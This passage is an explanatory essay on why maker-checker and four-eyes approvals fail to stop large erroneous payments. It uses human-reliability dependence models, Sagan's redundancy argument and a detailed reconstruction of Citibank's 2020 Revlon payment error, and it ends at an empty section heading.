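# Why maker-checker and four-eyes approvals fail to stop large erroneous payments

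## What maker-checker approval is and which errors it is meant to stop

Maker-checker approval is a procedure that banks use to control payments. One employee, the maker, enters a payment into a computer system, and a different employee, the checker, verifies the entry before the bank can send the money. Bankers also call this four-eyes approval because two people look at each payment. For some payments, a bank uses six-eyes approval, which adds a third person, the approver, who is usually senior and gives final consent. Fox's *Too Complex to Succeed* quotes a US court's description of the six-eyes procedure at Citibank, where the approver "serves as a final check on the maker and checker's work".

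That description comes from a lawsuit over a mistaken payment. In 2020, three Citibank employees in turn passed a payment that sent the lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon almost $900 million too much, even though nobody had skipped a step.

### One wire payment from instruction to release

Most of the payments in question are wires. FDIC (2024), guidance from the US agency that insures bank deposits, uses "wire" for large-value dollar payments that settle through either the Federal Reserve's Fedwire Funds Service or the Clearing House's interbank system, CHIPS. Suppose a machinery company wants to pay a supplier $2,400,000 over Fedwire.

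The company's treasurer sends the bank an instruction, which may arrive by phone, by fax or online, according to *Funds Transfer Operations (Wire Room)*, a handbook page from the FFIEC, the council in which US bank regulators agree on examination standards. Bank staff have to establish that the instruction is genuine. They usually do so with code words, a call back to the customer, and a corporate resolution that names the employees who may order payments. These checks establish who is asking, but nobody at the bank has yet checked whether $2,400,000 is the right amount.

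The maker now enters the instruction into a form, working from paper or another window. She types the amount, the receiving bank's routing number, the supplier's account number and a reference that ties the payment to its source document. A simple wire only requires copying these details, but for a complicated one she may also have to choose internal accounts and set options that determine how the system treats the money, so she needs to know what those options do.

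The message goes to a second terminal, where the checker sees the completed form. The checker's job is to compare it with the instruction and confirm that the details are accurate and that someone with authority ordered the payment. If the bank does not require a third approval, the payment can go out once the checker approves it.

If the bank requires a third person's approval, it holds the payment until that person gives it. The Federal Reserve (2019) described such a setting in FedPayments Manager, its web tool for preparing wires. A bank can hold every outgoing message above a dollar value it chooses until an employee with "Supervisor" access has reviewed it. The approver can ask for the source documents, but the screen shows a finished payment that two colleagues have already passed.

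After release, the message goes to the Federal Reserve, which credits the receiving bank's account. That credit is final, which the Federal Reserve's *Fedwire® Funds Service* page advertises as a benefit. Finality does benefit the recipient, but a sender who finds a mistake a minute later has to ask for the money back.

The maker and the checker can hold the same role. In the Federal Reserve's *Subscriber Access Level Descriptions*, a Funds Transfer Specialist can create, verify and submit payments. A bank needs at least two of these specialists, and by default the software stops each one from verifying a message that he or she created or was the last to update. So the person who makes one payment may well check the next, and both may have the same training and manual. Separating the roles is harder at small banks, where sending wires may be a part-time duty for one or two people. The FFIEC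 concedes that complete separation may be difficult there, and suggests rotating duties and putting payments that need an officer's review through an internal review procedure.

### Where the rule comes from

Maker-checker is based on an older and broader principle, separation of duties, which holds that no single employee should control every step of a transaction. Regulators treat it as part of internal control, the arrangements a bank uses to keep its own operations in order. NCUA's *Wire Transfer Internal Controls*, a guide for examiners of US credit unions, has them confirm that institutions with many employees divide wire transfer work among several people. The stated purpose of the guide's controls is to help protect against fraud and to ensure compliance with regulations and policies.

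The standard international reference is the Basel Committee's *Framework for Internal Control Systems in Banking Organisations* (1998). The Committee, a body of bank supervisors from many countries, sent it to supervisory authorities worldwide as a set of principles for supervising internal control, and still classes it as current. The Committee's core principle on internal control and audit, effective from April 2024 in the version reproduced in Better Regulation's *Principle 26* (2024), lists the framework among its reference documents.

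The four-eyes name has a more specific history in German law. A government bill of May 1975, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Zweiten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Gesetzes über das Kreditwesen* (1975), introduced the *Vieraugenprinzip*, or four-eyes principle. Several banks had recently collapsed, and the government wanted to restore public trust in the rest. The bill required the supervisor to refuse a licence to any bank without at least two managers, not counting those who served only in an honorary capacity.

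The government gave two reasons for requiring a bank to have two managers. If a sole manager goes on holiday or falls ill, nobody qualified is in charge. The drafters also thought that crimes at certain one-manager banks would probably not have happened if two managers had been running them. Neither reason concerns mistakes, and the rule did not require two people to approve a payment. The bill came closer to transactions in its treatment of large loans, for which the law already required a unanimous decision of all the managers. Until then, the supervisor had not been told when one manager granted such a loan alone and the others approved it afterwards. The drafters wanted banks to report these cases too.

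In OGH (2000), Austria's supreme court took a similar view, treating the four-eyes rule in Austrian banking law as a statutory limit on the authority of people who act for a bank, including branch managers. On this reading, the rule governs who can commit the bank and does not guarantee that the commitment is correct.

### Why the rule suits fraud better than error

A maker who wants to steal can enter a payment to an accomplice's account, but she cannot release it. She must either recruit the checker, who may report her, or hope that he approves the payment without looking, knowing that her user name is on the entry. These risks deter many people from trying, so the rule prevents much theft before a checker reviews any payment.

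These obstacles do not stop an honest mistake. The maker does not know she has made it, so nothing deters her, and she does not need an accomplice. **Insider fraud normally requires the checker to collude, but an error gets through if the checker just fails to notice it.** He can miss it without meaning any wrong, because he is tired, because he trusts a competent colleague, or because two people who share a task each put less effort into it, which psychologists call social loafing.

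The old software for sending wires shows which of these problems its designers had in mind. FFIEC's *FedLine* (2003) describes a DOS-based program, long since replaced, that banks used to reach Fedwire. Its "verification rule" had three settings. The least strict let operators verify their own entries. The next barred only the last person to update a message from verifying it, which FFIEC called acceptable. The strictest, which FFIEC recommended, barred anyone who had entered or updated the message.

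Follow an error through the in-between setting. Anna enters a payment and gets a digit of the account number wrong. Ben opens it, corrects the reference and saves. Anna, who is no longer the last to have updated the message, may now verify it. Two people have taken part, which makes a solo theft harder, and it is quite possible that nobody except Anna has looked at the account number. FFIEC justified the rule by the need to prevent unauthorised and potentially fraudulent messages, and for that purpose the involvement of two people is worth having. For catching Anna's digit it may be worth nothing. (The Federal Reserve's present default, which bars both the creator and the last person to update, closes this particular gap.)

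Regulators also considered error. FFIEC wanted access controls to guard against "inadvertent errors or omissions" as well as fraud, and on its wire-room page it asks for the second employee to check for accuracy. Software can require two user names on a payment and stop one person from holding both, but it cannot easily make sure that the second person read the form.

Forged customer instructions are also an exception to the contrast between fraud and error. When an outsider forges an instruction, the maker and the checker are both honest, and the fraud gets through the same way a mistake does, because neither of them notices it. Banks rely on call-backs and code words more than on the second signature to stop this type of fraud.

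### Three kinds of error

A checker's chance of catching an error depends heavily on what kind of error it is. The examples here all start from the machinery company's wire.

| Kind of error | Example | Entry compared with instruction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A slip of the hand | The instruction reads $2,400,000 and the maker types $24,000,000. | They differ |
| A correct entry made under a false belief about the system | The maker puts Friday's date, as instructed, in a field that she takes for the payment date; the system only prints it on the statement, and sends the money today. | They match |
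| A faithful entry of a wrong instruction | The treasurer misreads an invoice for $240,000 and orders $2,400,000, which the bank duly sends. | They match |

A checker's main task is to compare the entry with the instruction, which can reveal only slips, where the two differ. It can work well for slips because both are in front of the checker, who needs no special knowledge to see that one number has an extra zero.

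When the maker has a false belief about the system, catching the error depends on what the checker knows. A checker who knows what the date field really does will object, but one who learned the system from the maker, or from the same manual, will see what he would have typed himself and approve it. This is a shared misreading, a false belief that all the reviewers hold, so that none of them sees an error. The Revlon payment is an example, since all three Citibank employees, as Fox recounts, wrongly believed that a single setting would hold the principal back. To catch such an error before release, somebody has to check what the system is about to do with the money, which may differ from what the form seems to show.

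A wrong instruction is worse in one respect, because carefully comparing the form with the instruction makes everyone more confident in the wrong amount. The two match, so the checker can catch the error only with information from outside the instruction, such as the invoice or the fact that this company has never paid this supplier more than $300,000. Calling the customer may not help, because if the bank asks the treasurer whether he ordered $2,400,000, he will truthfully answer yes.

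Comparing a payment entry with the original order also misses duplicate payments. If two employees each enter the treasurer's order, both entries match it. To catch duplicates, FFIEC recommended a FedLine setting that automatically checks for reference numbers already in use.

The same error can have different labels at the company and at the bank. If the treasurer had simply typed an extra zero, it would have been a slip at the company, where a colleague with the invoice could have caught it. The bank would have received the wrong amount as an instruction from its customer.

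### Independent and primed checks

A second check on a payment can be independent or primed. An independent checker starts from the original instruction, without seeing the first person's result or conclusion. A primed checker already knows what the first person concluded and decides whether to agree.

FedLine supported both retyping and sight verification. An administrator could mark fields on the payment form that the second operator had to retype. If no fields were marked, the second operator still had to look over the message before releasing it, which FFIEC called "sight verification". Retyping is an independent check as long as the operator works from the payment instruction and not from a copy of the first entry. Sight verification primes the second operator because the first entry is already on the screen.

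A single payment could be checked by both retyping and visual review. FFIEC recommended that banks have at least the dollar amount retyped, and advised them to consider adding the account number, the routing number and other fields. At a bank that did only the minimum, a second person retyped the amount but only looked over the account number, so a wrong account number could get through if it looked right.

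Regulators' use of "independent" can mislead, because it refers only to who does the check. When FFIEC asks for an "independent employee" to verify a wire, it means somebody other than the maker. The Federal Reserve likewise requires "independent verification" of the files that banks submit to its National Settlement Service, and by default the verifier must not be the last person who updated the file. Requiring a second person addresses fraud, where the danger is one person acting alone. Catching errors depends on the checker having independent evidence, and a checker who works from the same completed form as the maker has little. An approver usually has less, because he also knows that the checker said yes.

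Even an independent check can miss an error in the original order. If the treasurer mistakenly orders a payment of $2,400,000, a second operator who retypes the amount from that order will enter the same figure as the maker.

### Checks before and after release

Some pre-release checks need no human judgment at the moment of payment. The Federal Reserve lets a bank block outgoing wires that exceed a set dollar value or that staff submit outside set hours. Such a block is a hard limit if the user cannot dismiss it, and in FedPayments Manager only a user with supervisor access can change the settings. A hard limit on value applies equally to all three kinds of error because it blocks any payment above the limit, whatever the reason the amount is too large. However, it does not stop a wrong payment below the limit.

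Other checks happen after a payment is released. One is reconciliation, which means comparing what the bank paid or posted with what it expected to pay. FFIEC asked for prompt reconciliation and for someone other than the system's administrator to review the printed log of FedLine activity, mainly so that an administrator who could bypass the other controls would still be monitored. The same records also help staff find mistakes, and FFIEC says wire software typically keeps the last five to seven days of transfers online so that staff can trace errors and problems.

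Reconciliation has one real advantage over the checker, which is that it works from what the system did. It can therefore expose a false belief about the system that everyone shared when the payment was entered. For example, the form may be dated Friday, but reconciliation shows that the account is already $2,400,000 short on Tuesday. By then the supplier's bank has the money, and the credit is final.

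## How much a second or third reviewer can add, in numbers

Suppose a bank sends a million payments a year and its makers get one in every 1,000 wrong, creating 1,000 bad payments. A checker and then an approver review every payment, and each would miss one wrong payment in ten. If either notices an error, the bank corrects it before release. The number of bad payments that still go out depends heavily on whether the approver tends to miss the same ones as the checker.

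These rates are illustrative and don't come from any bank's records, but analysts of nuclear plants use figures of about this size. In a 1983 guide for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), Bell and Swain put most error probabilities for plant tasks at around one in 1,000. A calculation in a 1980 draft handbook for the NRC uses 0.1 as the chance that an error goes uncorrected. Payment staff may do better or worse than either figure.

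The counts also don't reflect the size of the payments. Ten bad payments of $500 each count the same as ten that include one for $900 million.

### If the reviewers are independent

Two reviewers are statistically independent if the approver is no more likely to miss an error that the checker missed than any other error. If the checker misses 100 of the 1,000 bad payments, an independent approver who also misses one in ten will let 10 of those 100 through. A third independent reviewer of the same quality would let one through. If reviewers really were independent, a bank could make mistaken payments as rare as it liked by adding more of them.

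Having two people check a payment separately is easier than making their errors statistically independent, because both can still misread a badly printed 3 as an 8.

### Five levels of dependence

The usual way to quantify dependence comes from nuclear engineering. Swain and Guttmann set it out in Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*, which reached its final edition in 1983. Their method estimates the probability that someone fails at a task, given that the task just before it failed. Analysts should use data on this probability if they have any; otherwise, they pick one of five levels of dependence and apply the formula for that level.

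The table's formulas are from the handbook's 1983 edition, as reprinted in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026). THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, is the handbook's method. N is the reviewer's own miss rate, here 0.1. The last three columns show how many of the 1,000 bad payments get through.

| Dependence | Chance of a miss after the previous person has failed | With N = 0.1 | Checker only | Checker and approver | With a third reviewer |
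| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | N | 0.10 | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 0.145 | 145 | 21 | 3 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 0.229 | 229 | 52 | 12 |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 0.55 | 550 | 303 | 166 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Each formula raises the miss rate above N by a fraction of the gap between N and 1: a twentieth for low dependence, a seventh for moderate and half for high. If N is 0.1, the gap is 0.9, so high dependence raises the reviewer's chance of a miss by 0.45, to 0.55. Because the maker's mistake also counts as a failure, the 0.55 applies to both the checker and the approver. About 300 bad payments then get through, thirty times as many as under independence.

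Swain and Guttmann assumed that performance on a task depends only on the task immediately before it, so the approver's chance of missing an error depends on what the checker did and not separately on what the maker did. They admitted that this assumption was not entirely valid, but kept it because their basic error rates were too uncertain to justify a more detailed model.

Applying 0.55 to the checker is debatable, because his miss rate of one in ten is already a rate for wrong payments and may include the maker's influence on him. If high dependence arises only between the checker and the approver, the checker misses 100 bad payments and the approver misses 55 of those. That is far fewer than 300, but still more than five times the figure for independent reviewers.

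The draft for the NRC describes full independence between a worker and the person checking the work as "most unusual". Complete dependence between two people is also unlikely, though less so. Dependence grows when two tasks are close together in time and place, and when the people doing them have similar status, training and responsibility. A maker and a checker at a bank who hold the same role and see the same form minutes apart meet most of these conditions.

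A difference in rank does not remove the problem. Bell and Swain, in their guide for the NRC, expected control-room staff to follow their supervisor's line of thought, so they assumed that a crowded control room would do no better than one with three licensed operators.

Swain and Guttmann used a tax return to illustrate that the kind of error matters as well. Someone who adds a column of figures from the top down, and immediately checks it the same way, will probably repeat any mistake, so they assigned high dependence. Adding upwards the second time reduces the dependence to low but not to zero, because a handwritten 3 that looked like an 8 will probably look like an 8 again. If the person waits a day and redoes the sums from scratch, the arithmetic errors become practically independent. But even after a delay, the person will probably misread an ambiguous instruction on the form the same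 way, so for that kind of error they recommended assuming high or complete dependence.

That taxpayer is checking his own work, but the same distinction applies to two bank employees. A mistyped digit is like an arithmetic error, and a false belief about what a date field does is like a misreading of the ambiguous instruction. In another of the handbook's examples, a taxpayer gives a tax firm a believable but wrong record of his expenses. The firm cannot detect the error, so its work depends completely on his. A bank that accurately enters a customer's wrong order is in the same position.

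Swain and Guttmann chose the percentages in the formulas by judgement, as interim values that would give believable answers. They had earlier placed the three middle levels at roughly 25%, 50% and 75% of the way to certainty, but dropped that scheme because the jump from zero to low dependence was too large. Under that scheme, high dependence would let about 600 bad payments through instead of 300.

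Yang and Park point out that analysts have nonetheless used the published formulas unchanged for more than four decades. Yang and Park's own preliminary estimates come from students who ran a start-up procedure on a simplified nuclear simulator. For eight pairs of actions, the two counted how often a student who failed at the earlier action also failed at the later one. The degree of dependence ranged from about 20% to 100%. In the payment example, 20% dependence would let 78 bad payments through, and 100% would let through all 1,000.

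This evidence is weak. Each pair had 12 to 16 trials and only one or two joint failures. Yang and Park list only pairs with at least one joint failure, which favours high estimates, and the same student performed both actions. A bank therefore cannot use the figures to estimate how dependent its checkers are, though they also do not support assuming independence by default.

In a newer NRC model, published in 2021, the analyst works out how the first failure changes the situation in which the next person acts. This is a natural way to think about an approver, who sees a payment only after the checker has passed it.

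### Errors that nobody can see

Reviewers can also miss the same errors without influencing each other. Suppose that 50 of the maker's 1,000 errors (5%) rest on a shared misreading, like the three Citibank employees' belief about their software. In those 50 cases, the form looks right to everybody. Each reviewer independently misses a tenth of the other 950 errors.

The checker now passes 145 bad payments: 50 that he cannot recognise and 95 that he overlooks. The approver reduces the 95 to 9.5 but cannot recognise the 50 either, so about 60 go out. Another equally good reviewer would reduce the 9.5 to about one, so about 51 would go out, and even a tenth reviewer would leave the 50 that none of them can recognise.

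For E errors, a shared proportion s, a miss rate m on the remaining errors, and n reviewers, the number that get through is

E × [s + (1 − s) × mⁿ].

The number of reviewers, n, appears only in the second term, which shrinks towards zero as n grows, leaving E × s, here 50. **Neither adding equally trained reviewers nor making reviewers more careful can bring the number of bad payments below 50.** If the checker and the approver each missed one visible error in twenty instead of one in ten, 52 bad payments would go out instead of 60. Halving the proportion of shared misreadings, with both reviewers still missing one visible error in ten, would reduce the 60 to about 35.

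The approver catches nine in ten of the errors he is able to see, but he still passes 41% of the 145 bad payments that the checker passes. A manager who saw only the totals might well blame him for deferring to the checker or not reading the form. A third reviewer would look even worse, passing 86% of the bad payments that reached him, because the checker and approver would already have removed most of those with visible errors.

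The handbook's formulas are too optimistic for a shared misreading, because none of the reviewers can see the error. Under the formulas for high dependence, each reviewer passes 55% of the errors that reach them, however many reviewers came before. Five reviewers would therefore let through about 5% of errors, and a long enough chain would eventually catch almost all of them.

If two reviewers find the same errors hard to spot, squaring their average miss rate underestimates the chance that both miss an error. The chance that both miss a randomly chosen error is the square of the average miss rate plus the variance of the miss rate across errors. In the example, the average miss rate is 0.145 and its square is 0.021, which would give 21 bad payments. The variance of 0.0385 adds about 38 more, for a total of about 60.

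This also limits what a bank can learn by testing its reviewers. Cut the Knot's *Proofreading Example* explains a method, used by Feller and Pólya, for estimating how many misprints two proofreaders have both missed. If one finds A errors, the other finds B, and C errors appear on both lists, the total number of errors, including those both missed, is roughly A × B / C. A bank could apply the method by having two people review the same payments separately.

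If the reviewers are independent and have no shared misreading, each finds 900 errors and 810 are on both lists. The formula gives a total of 1,000. The two have found 990 between them, so the bank correctly concludes that 10 remain. With the shared misreading, each finds 855 and about 770 are on both lists. The formula then gives a total of 950, so the bank concludes that its reviewers have missed about 10 errors when they have missed about 60. The estimate leaves out all 50 errors hidden by the shared misreading. To find those, the bank needs evidence from outside the review, such as a reconciliation or a call from a puzzled recipient.

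### When each reviewer tries less hard

The calculations so far hold only if people review as carefully in company as they do alone, and social loafing would make them less careful. A lone reviewer who catches 90% of errors misses 100 of the 1,000. Suppose the bank adds a second, independent reviewer, and each relaxes a little because the other is there. If each now catches a proportion c of the errors, together they miss (1 − c)², which equals the lone reviewer's 10% when c is about 68%. If c is lower than that, the two reviewers miss more errors than the lone reviewer did. With three reviewers, the break-even point is about 54%.

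If two reviewers work independently, each one's catch rate can fall from 90% to 68% before the pair does no better than a single reviewer who catches 90%. Dependence between them makes that margin much smaller. With high dependence, the pair's chance of missing an error is m × (1 + m)/2, where m is each reviewer's own miss rate. This reaches 10% when m is about 17%, so a fall from 90% to 83% is enough to cancel the benefit of the second reviewer. Psychologists have measured how far effort falls when people share a check, and the size of that fall determines whether a real pair catches more errors than one reviewer working alone.

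Watson and Sides (2018), in *Check Mate*, a paper on human checking in hazardous industries, write that dependence between reviewers sometimes makes one person better than two. The pair can do worse only if the approver's presence also makes someone else less careful. If the checker works as well as before, an approver who passes everything without reading it still leaves only the 100 errors that the checker missed.

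That does seem to happen. Their firm reviewed checking at a British nuclear operator and found that two-person checks had become a superficial routine. Some staff relied on someone else to spot errors, and some hesitated to question the work of people who outranked them.

### Sagan's argument that more layers can reduce safety

After the September 11, 2001 attacks, experts told the US Congress that nuclear sites needed more guards. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the political scientist Sagan (2004) answered that more guards might produce less security. He gave three reasons, which he called common-mode error, social shirking and overcompensation.

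A common-mode error is a failure that defeats several layers at once. For example, if all the reviewers misread a payment in the same way, an extra reviewer adds no protection, but the shared misreading alone doesn't make that reviewer harmful. Adding guards can itself create a hazard, because each new guard is one more person inside the fence who might be disloyal. Similarly, each additional approver at a bank is another person with the power to release money, who could use it to commit fraud.

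Social shirking is the loafing described above, and it does harm once effort falls below the thresholds. Overcompensation means taking more risk because one feels protected. A maker who knows three people will look at her entry may type faster. Her managers may put up with a confusing screen or decide they don't need a hard limit.

Makers would only have to relax a little to cancel the benefit of a third reviewer. When 5% of errors are shared misreadings, the third reviewer reduces bad payments from about 60 to 51. If the makers then got 1,170 payments wrong instead of 1,000, with the same mix of errors, the total would return to about 60. If all the errors were visible and the reviewers independent, the makers would have to make ten times as many errors to cancel the benefit. Sagan's warning is therefore strongest where an extra reviewer adds little.

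Ghaffarzadegan tested the argument in *How a System Backfires* by simulating a simplified security system and repeatedly adding guards. The results supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms, including common-mode error. Because the simulation was built on Sagan's hypotheses, it can show that these mechanisms can produce the effect, but not how often this happens in real organisations.

*Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle* (Carroll, 2004), published in the same issue of *Risk Analysis* as Sagan's article, distinguishes redundancy as engineers design it from redundancy as people operate it. It describes two pilots who were supposed to identify two helicopters independently. The second pilot could not get a clear view and reported only that he saw two helicopters. Each pilot assumed that the other had identified them correctly, so the procedure did not produce two independent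 identifications.

On this view, the result depends very little on the number of layers and mostly on what each person can see and do. Watson and Sides reach a similar position from a practical angle. They found little evidence that two-person checks work and blame much of the trouble on poor design, such as letting the first person tell the second what to expect.

The payment example shows how much the design of the review could matter. If the bank with 60 bad payments a year adds a third reviewer who catches 90% of the visible errors but learned the system from the same manual as everybody else, 51 will still go out. About 30 will go out if it instead adds a reviewer who catches only half of the visible errors but also catches half of the errors the others cannot see, by checking what the system is about to do with the money.

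## What the three reviewers saw in Citibank's 2020 Revlon payment

The Revlon payment is unusually well documented for a bank error because Citibank sued to get its money back and had to explain to a court how it had lost it. Judge Jesse Furman tried the case in New York in December 2020 and published detailed findings of fact in February 2021 (*In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*, on Justia). He had sworn statements from all three employees, their emails, and an image of the screen on which the maker had entered the payment. Furman ruled that the lenders who had refused to return about $500 million could keep it, but the Second Circuit appeals court overturned his judgment in *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022). The court did not disturb his account of the payment and repeated it almost word for word.

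### Why an interest payment was entered as a loan payoff

In 2016 Revlon borrowed $1.8 billion from a group of lenders. Citibank, the loan's administrative agent, collected Revlon's payments and passed them on. By August 2020 Revlon still owed 315 lenders about $894 million of principal. Five of them, all managed by the investment firm Angelo Gordon, were about to exchange their share of this loan for a share of a newer one, in what bankers call a roll-up. The lender in a roll-up normally receives the interest it has earned so far, but no principal in cash, because the new loan replaces the old one.

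Citibank's loan software, Flexcube, could not easily pay interest to only five of the 315 lenders. The bank had run into the same problem in June, when other Revlon lenders rolled up. Paying only those lenders would have taken a "very manual process", so Citibank had paid interest to everyone in their part of the loan. For the August roll-up, Revlon agreed to pay all 315 lenders their interest 17 days early and sent Citibank about $7.8 million to cover it.

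The easiest and perhaps only way to carry out the roll-up in Flexcube was to enter it as if Revlon were paying off the whole loan. The software would then calculate interest for every lender. The maker would send the principal to a "wash account", an internal Citibank account for entries that move no cash out of the bank. Other staff would later rebuild the loan without the five departing lenders.

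This workaround made the size of the payment useless as a warning sign, because the form was supposed to show a principal amount of almost $900 million. The reviewers could catch the mistake only by checking where Flexcube would send the money.

Most payments Citibank processed in Flexcube went to outsiders, so the software sent every payment out of the bank as a wire unless the maker overrode that default. An incomplete override therefore had the same effect as an order to pay the lenders.

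### Three fields, of which the maker set one

Under Citibank's Fund Sighting Manual, the maker had to override the default by ticking a box for each of three fields, FRONT, FUND and PRINCIPAL, and entering the wash account number in each. Furman found that all three employees believed setting the PRINCIPAL field alone was enough.

The law firm Lowenstein Sandler's commentary *Citibank's $900 Million Black Swan* describes the payment screen, on which the maker had directed PRINCIPAL to an internal ledger account and chosen to overwrite the default settlement instruction. A reviewer checking where the principal was going would naturally look at the PRINCIPAL field and find the right account there.

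The Citibank team handling the loan learned of the roll-up at about 4:00 p.m. Eastern time on 11 August and received an instruction to send the principal to the wash account. At 4:54 p.m. the team heard that Revlon's interest money had arrived and that it could go ahead. Arokia Raj, a team manager employed by the outsourcing company Wipro, asked his Wipro colleague Santhosh Kuppusamy Ravi to enter the transaction. Ravi was the maker, Raj was the checker, and Vincent Fratta, a senior manager at Citibank in Delaware, was the approver.

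Ravi built the transaction between 5:15 and 5:45 p.m. He set PRINCIPAL to the wash account and left FRONT and FUND unchanged. He then emailed Raj for approval, summarizing in one line that principal would go to the wash account and interest to the account from which Citibank pays lenders.

Raj reviewed the transaction and concluded that only the interest would leave the bank. He emailed Fratta for final approval, noting "Principal set to Wash". Fratta replied, "Looks good, please proceed. Principal is going to wash."

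These emails show that everyone understood the plan. If Ravi had thought Revlon was repaying its lenders, his summary would have exposed the misunderstanding and Raj could have corrected it. But the emails could not show whether the settings would carry out the plan. Raj wrote about how someone had "set" a field, and Fratta then wrote about where the money was "going", without any new evidence in between.

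To check an entry like this one, a reviewer has to predict what the software will do and compare that with the plan. Ravi, Raj and Fratta all relied on the same false rule, that principal stays in the bank if the PRINCIPAL field contains the wash account. The entry was correct under that rule, so even a reviewer who applied it carefully would approve the payment. In the earlier calculation, this payment belongs among the 50 errors that nobody can recognise.

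The emails also primed the later reviewers, since Raj and Fratta each received the conclusion with the request to approve it. Raj also had reason to expect the right result because he had given Ravi the job. It is hard to say how much this mattered. A reviewer who knows the three-field rule might skip the fields after reading in an email that the principal is set to wash. But Raj and Fratta did not know the rule, so they would probably have approved the same screen without any summary. The case is therefore much better evidence for the effect of a shared misreading than for that of priming.

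### A warning that was true of both payments

Fratta's approval was the last of the three, but Raj still had to release the payment. When he went to do so, Flexcube displayed a warning that staff called a "stop sign": "Account used is Wire Account and Funds will be sent out of the bank." Raj clicked "YES" to continue.

He had read the warning correctly. Funds were supposed to leave the bank, because the lenders were due $7.8 million in interest. The warning gave no amount and didn't show whether the money leaving was interest, principal or both. Raj could have seen the same words if Ravi had set all three fields, since the interest would still have gone out by wire.

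A warning can change a reasonable person's mind only if it is more likely to appear when something is wrong than when everything is right. In Bayes' rule, the odds that the entry is wrong after the warning are

prior odds × P(warning if wrong) / P(warning if right).

Suppose Raj thought there was one chance in 1,000 that the entry was wrong. If the warning was certain to appear whether or not the entry was wrong, seeing it should have left his estimate at one in 1,000. A confirmation showing the total about to leave the bank, roughly $902 million, would have been evidence of an error, because that figure was impossible if the plan was working.

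The same warning could have stopped the error if Ravi had moved the principal in a separate, purely internal transaction. No money should then have left Citibank, so Raj would have had reason to stop when he read that funds were about to go out. But the workaround combined the internal transfer with a real interest payment to the lenders, so Raj could assume the warning referred to the interest.

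By his own account, Raj clicked "YES" because he intended to send the interest, and the warning fitted that intention. That is enough to explain his click, but habit may also have played a part. In a court declaration reported by Asia Insurance Post, Fratta said the bank can process hundreds of wires a day through Flexcube. If the stop sign appeared on ordinary wires, as its wording suggests, staff regularly had good reason to click through it.

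### The screenshots that showed $894 million as paid

Shortly after 6:00 p.m., Raj emailed the team to confirm that the principal was set to wash and that the investors had received their interest. At 6:53 p.m., Ravi sent him the supporting documents, including the approval emails, a record of the money received from Revlon, and screenshots from Flexcube. The screenshots showed both $7.8 million in interest and $894 million in principal under "Amount Paid".

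Ravi noticed nothing wrong. He thought Flexcube was showing the principal as "paid" to the wash account. The wires had already gone, so he could not have prevented the payment, but if he had noticed the error, Citibank might have started asking for its money back that evening instead of the following afternoon.

Seeing the amount was not enough to alert Ravi to the error. He expected the $894 million shown in the screenshots, since the plan did involve moving that sum. The screenshots didn't clearly state that the money had left the bank, so he could assume the wrong destination. The stop sign had made the destination clear but omitted the amount, and a display would have had to show both together to contradict the plan.

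Citibank had figures that would have exposed the error. At about 5:30 p.m., the team had sent the lenders statements of the interest they were about to receive. For one fund managed by the investment firm Symphony, the figure was $29,544.59. After releasing the wires, Citibank generated a confirmation showing that it had sent the same fund $3,411,436.99, about 115 times as much. Anyone who compared the two documents would have seen the problem without knowing anything about FRONT or FUND. But the confirmation came only after the payment, and the approvals that evening did not require comparing the interest statements with what Flexcube was about to send.

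### Discovery by reconciliation, and the first diagnosis

Around 9:00 the next morning, Raj began a routine reconciliation. He opened an application that lists "cash breaks", which are discrepancies between the previous day's credits and debits. He quickly found many, for surprisingly large amounts, and realised that the principal had gone to the lenders.

Raj had checked and released the payment himself about 15 hours earlier. He had learned nothing new about Flexcube overnight and still believed the PRINCIPAL field was enough. He found the error because he could see in the reconciliation where the money had gone and no longer had to predict what the settings would do.

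He still believed the same thing about the field after the discovery. At 9:37 a.m. he wrote to Fratta that the principal had been set to wash but seemed to have gone out anyway, and asked whether to report this to the technology staff. Fratta also suspected a technical fault, and at 9:52 a.m. he told his manager, Vincent Farrell, the head of North American loan operations, that the wires appeared to have gone "out the door".

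At 10:26 a.m. Fratta asked the technology support group for help, attaching screenshots that he wrote showed "boxes checked appropriately for the principal components". He then forwarded the message to his team under the subject line "Urgent Wash Account Does not Work" and warned that Flexcube would send their payments to lenders and borrowers. Ravi sent support his own report and screenshots at 10:46 a.m.

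Fratta and Ravi's first reaction to the error is the strongest evidence in the case of a shared misreading. They knew that almost $900 million had gone out by mistake, and they had every reason to look for a fault in the entry. They looked at it again, still thought it was correct, and blamed the software. That was a sensible diagnosis for people who were sure of the rule, because a correct entry that produces the wrong payment points to a fault in the program. But Flexcube had treated the entry as the manual described.

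Ravi, Raj and Fratta wrote their emails before there was a lawsuit, which makes their later testimony more credible. The testimony alone is weaker evidence because they were witnesses for Citibank, which was trying to recover its money as a mistaken payment. Each also had a personal reason to say he had misunderstood the software, which is less embarrassing than approving $894 million without looking. But Fratta probably would not have sent the support group a picture of the two unset fields if he had known that they mattered.

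Fratta learned about the missing settings during the day. At 1:53 p.m. he told colleagues that there had been a "processing error", and at about 2:25 p.m. Citibank began asking the lenders to return the principal. Fratta later said, according to Banking Dive, that he came to accept "that I was one of the humans responsible for the error". At the trial, according to Asia Insurance Post, Farrell also called it a processing error and not a "fat-finger mistake", the bankers' term for pressing the wrong key.

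### How closely the approver looked

Furman established what Fratta believed and what he wrote when he approved the payment, but did not describe which screens Fratta opened beforehand or how long he spent on them. A later BTW Media analysis says the approver reviewed screenshots, but Furman's account of the exchange contains only Raj's request and Fratta's reply. Fratta may have studied the entry and misread it, or he may have relied on Raj's note, and he could have written "Looks good" in either case.

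If he relied on the note, he may have been social loafing, or he may simply have trusted a colleague who had already done the check. The payment therefore cannot show how much effort a third reviewer makes. More effort on the same screen would probably have changed nothing, because when Fratta rechecked the entry the next morning, he concluded that the boxes were correctly ticked.

An approver who thought $894 million justified checking the manual would have found that all three fields had to be set, which could have changed the outcome. But people seldom look up a rule they think they know, and nothing Fratta had received gave him a reason to doubt his understanding. Raj had written in his email that the principal was set to wash, and as Fratta understood Flexcube, the screen showed the same thing.

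### Interface, training, outsourcing and haste

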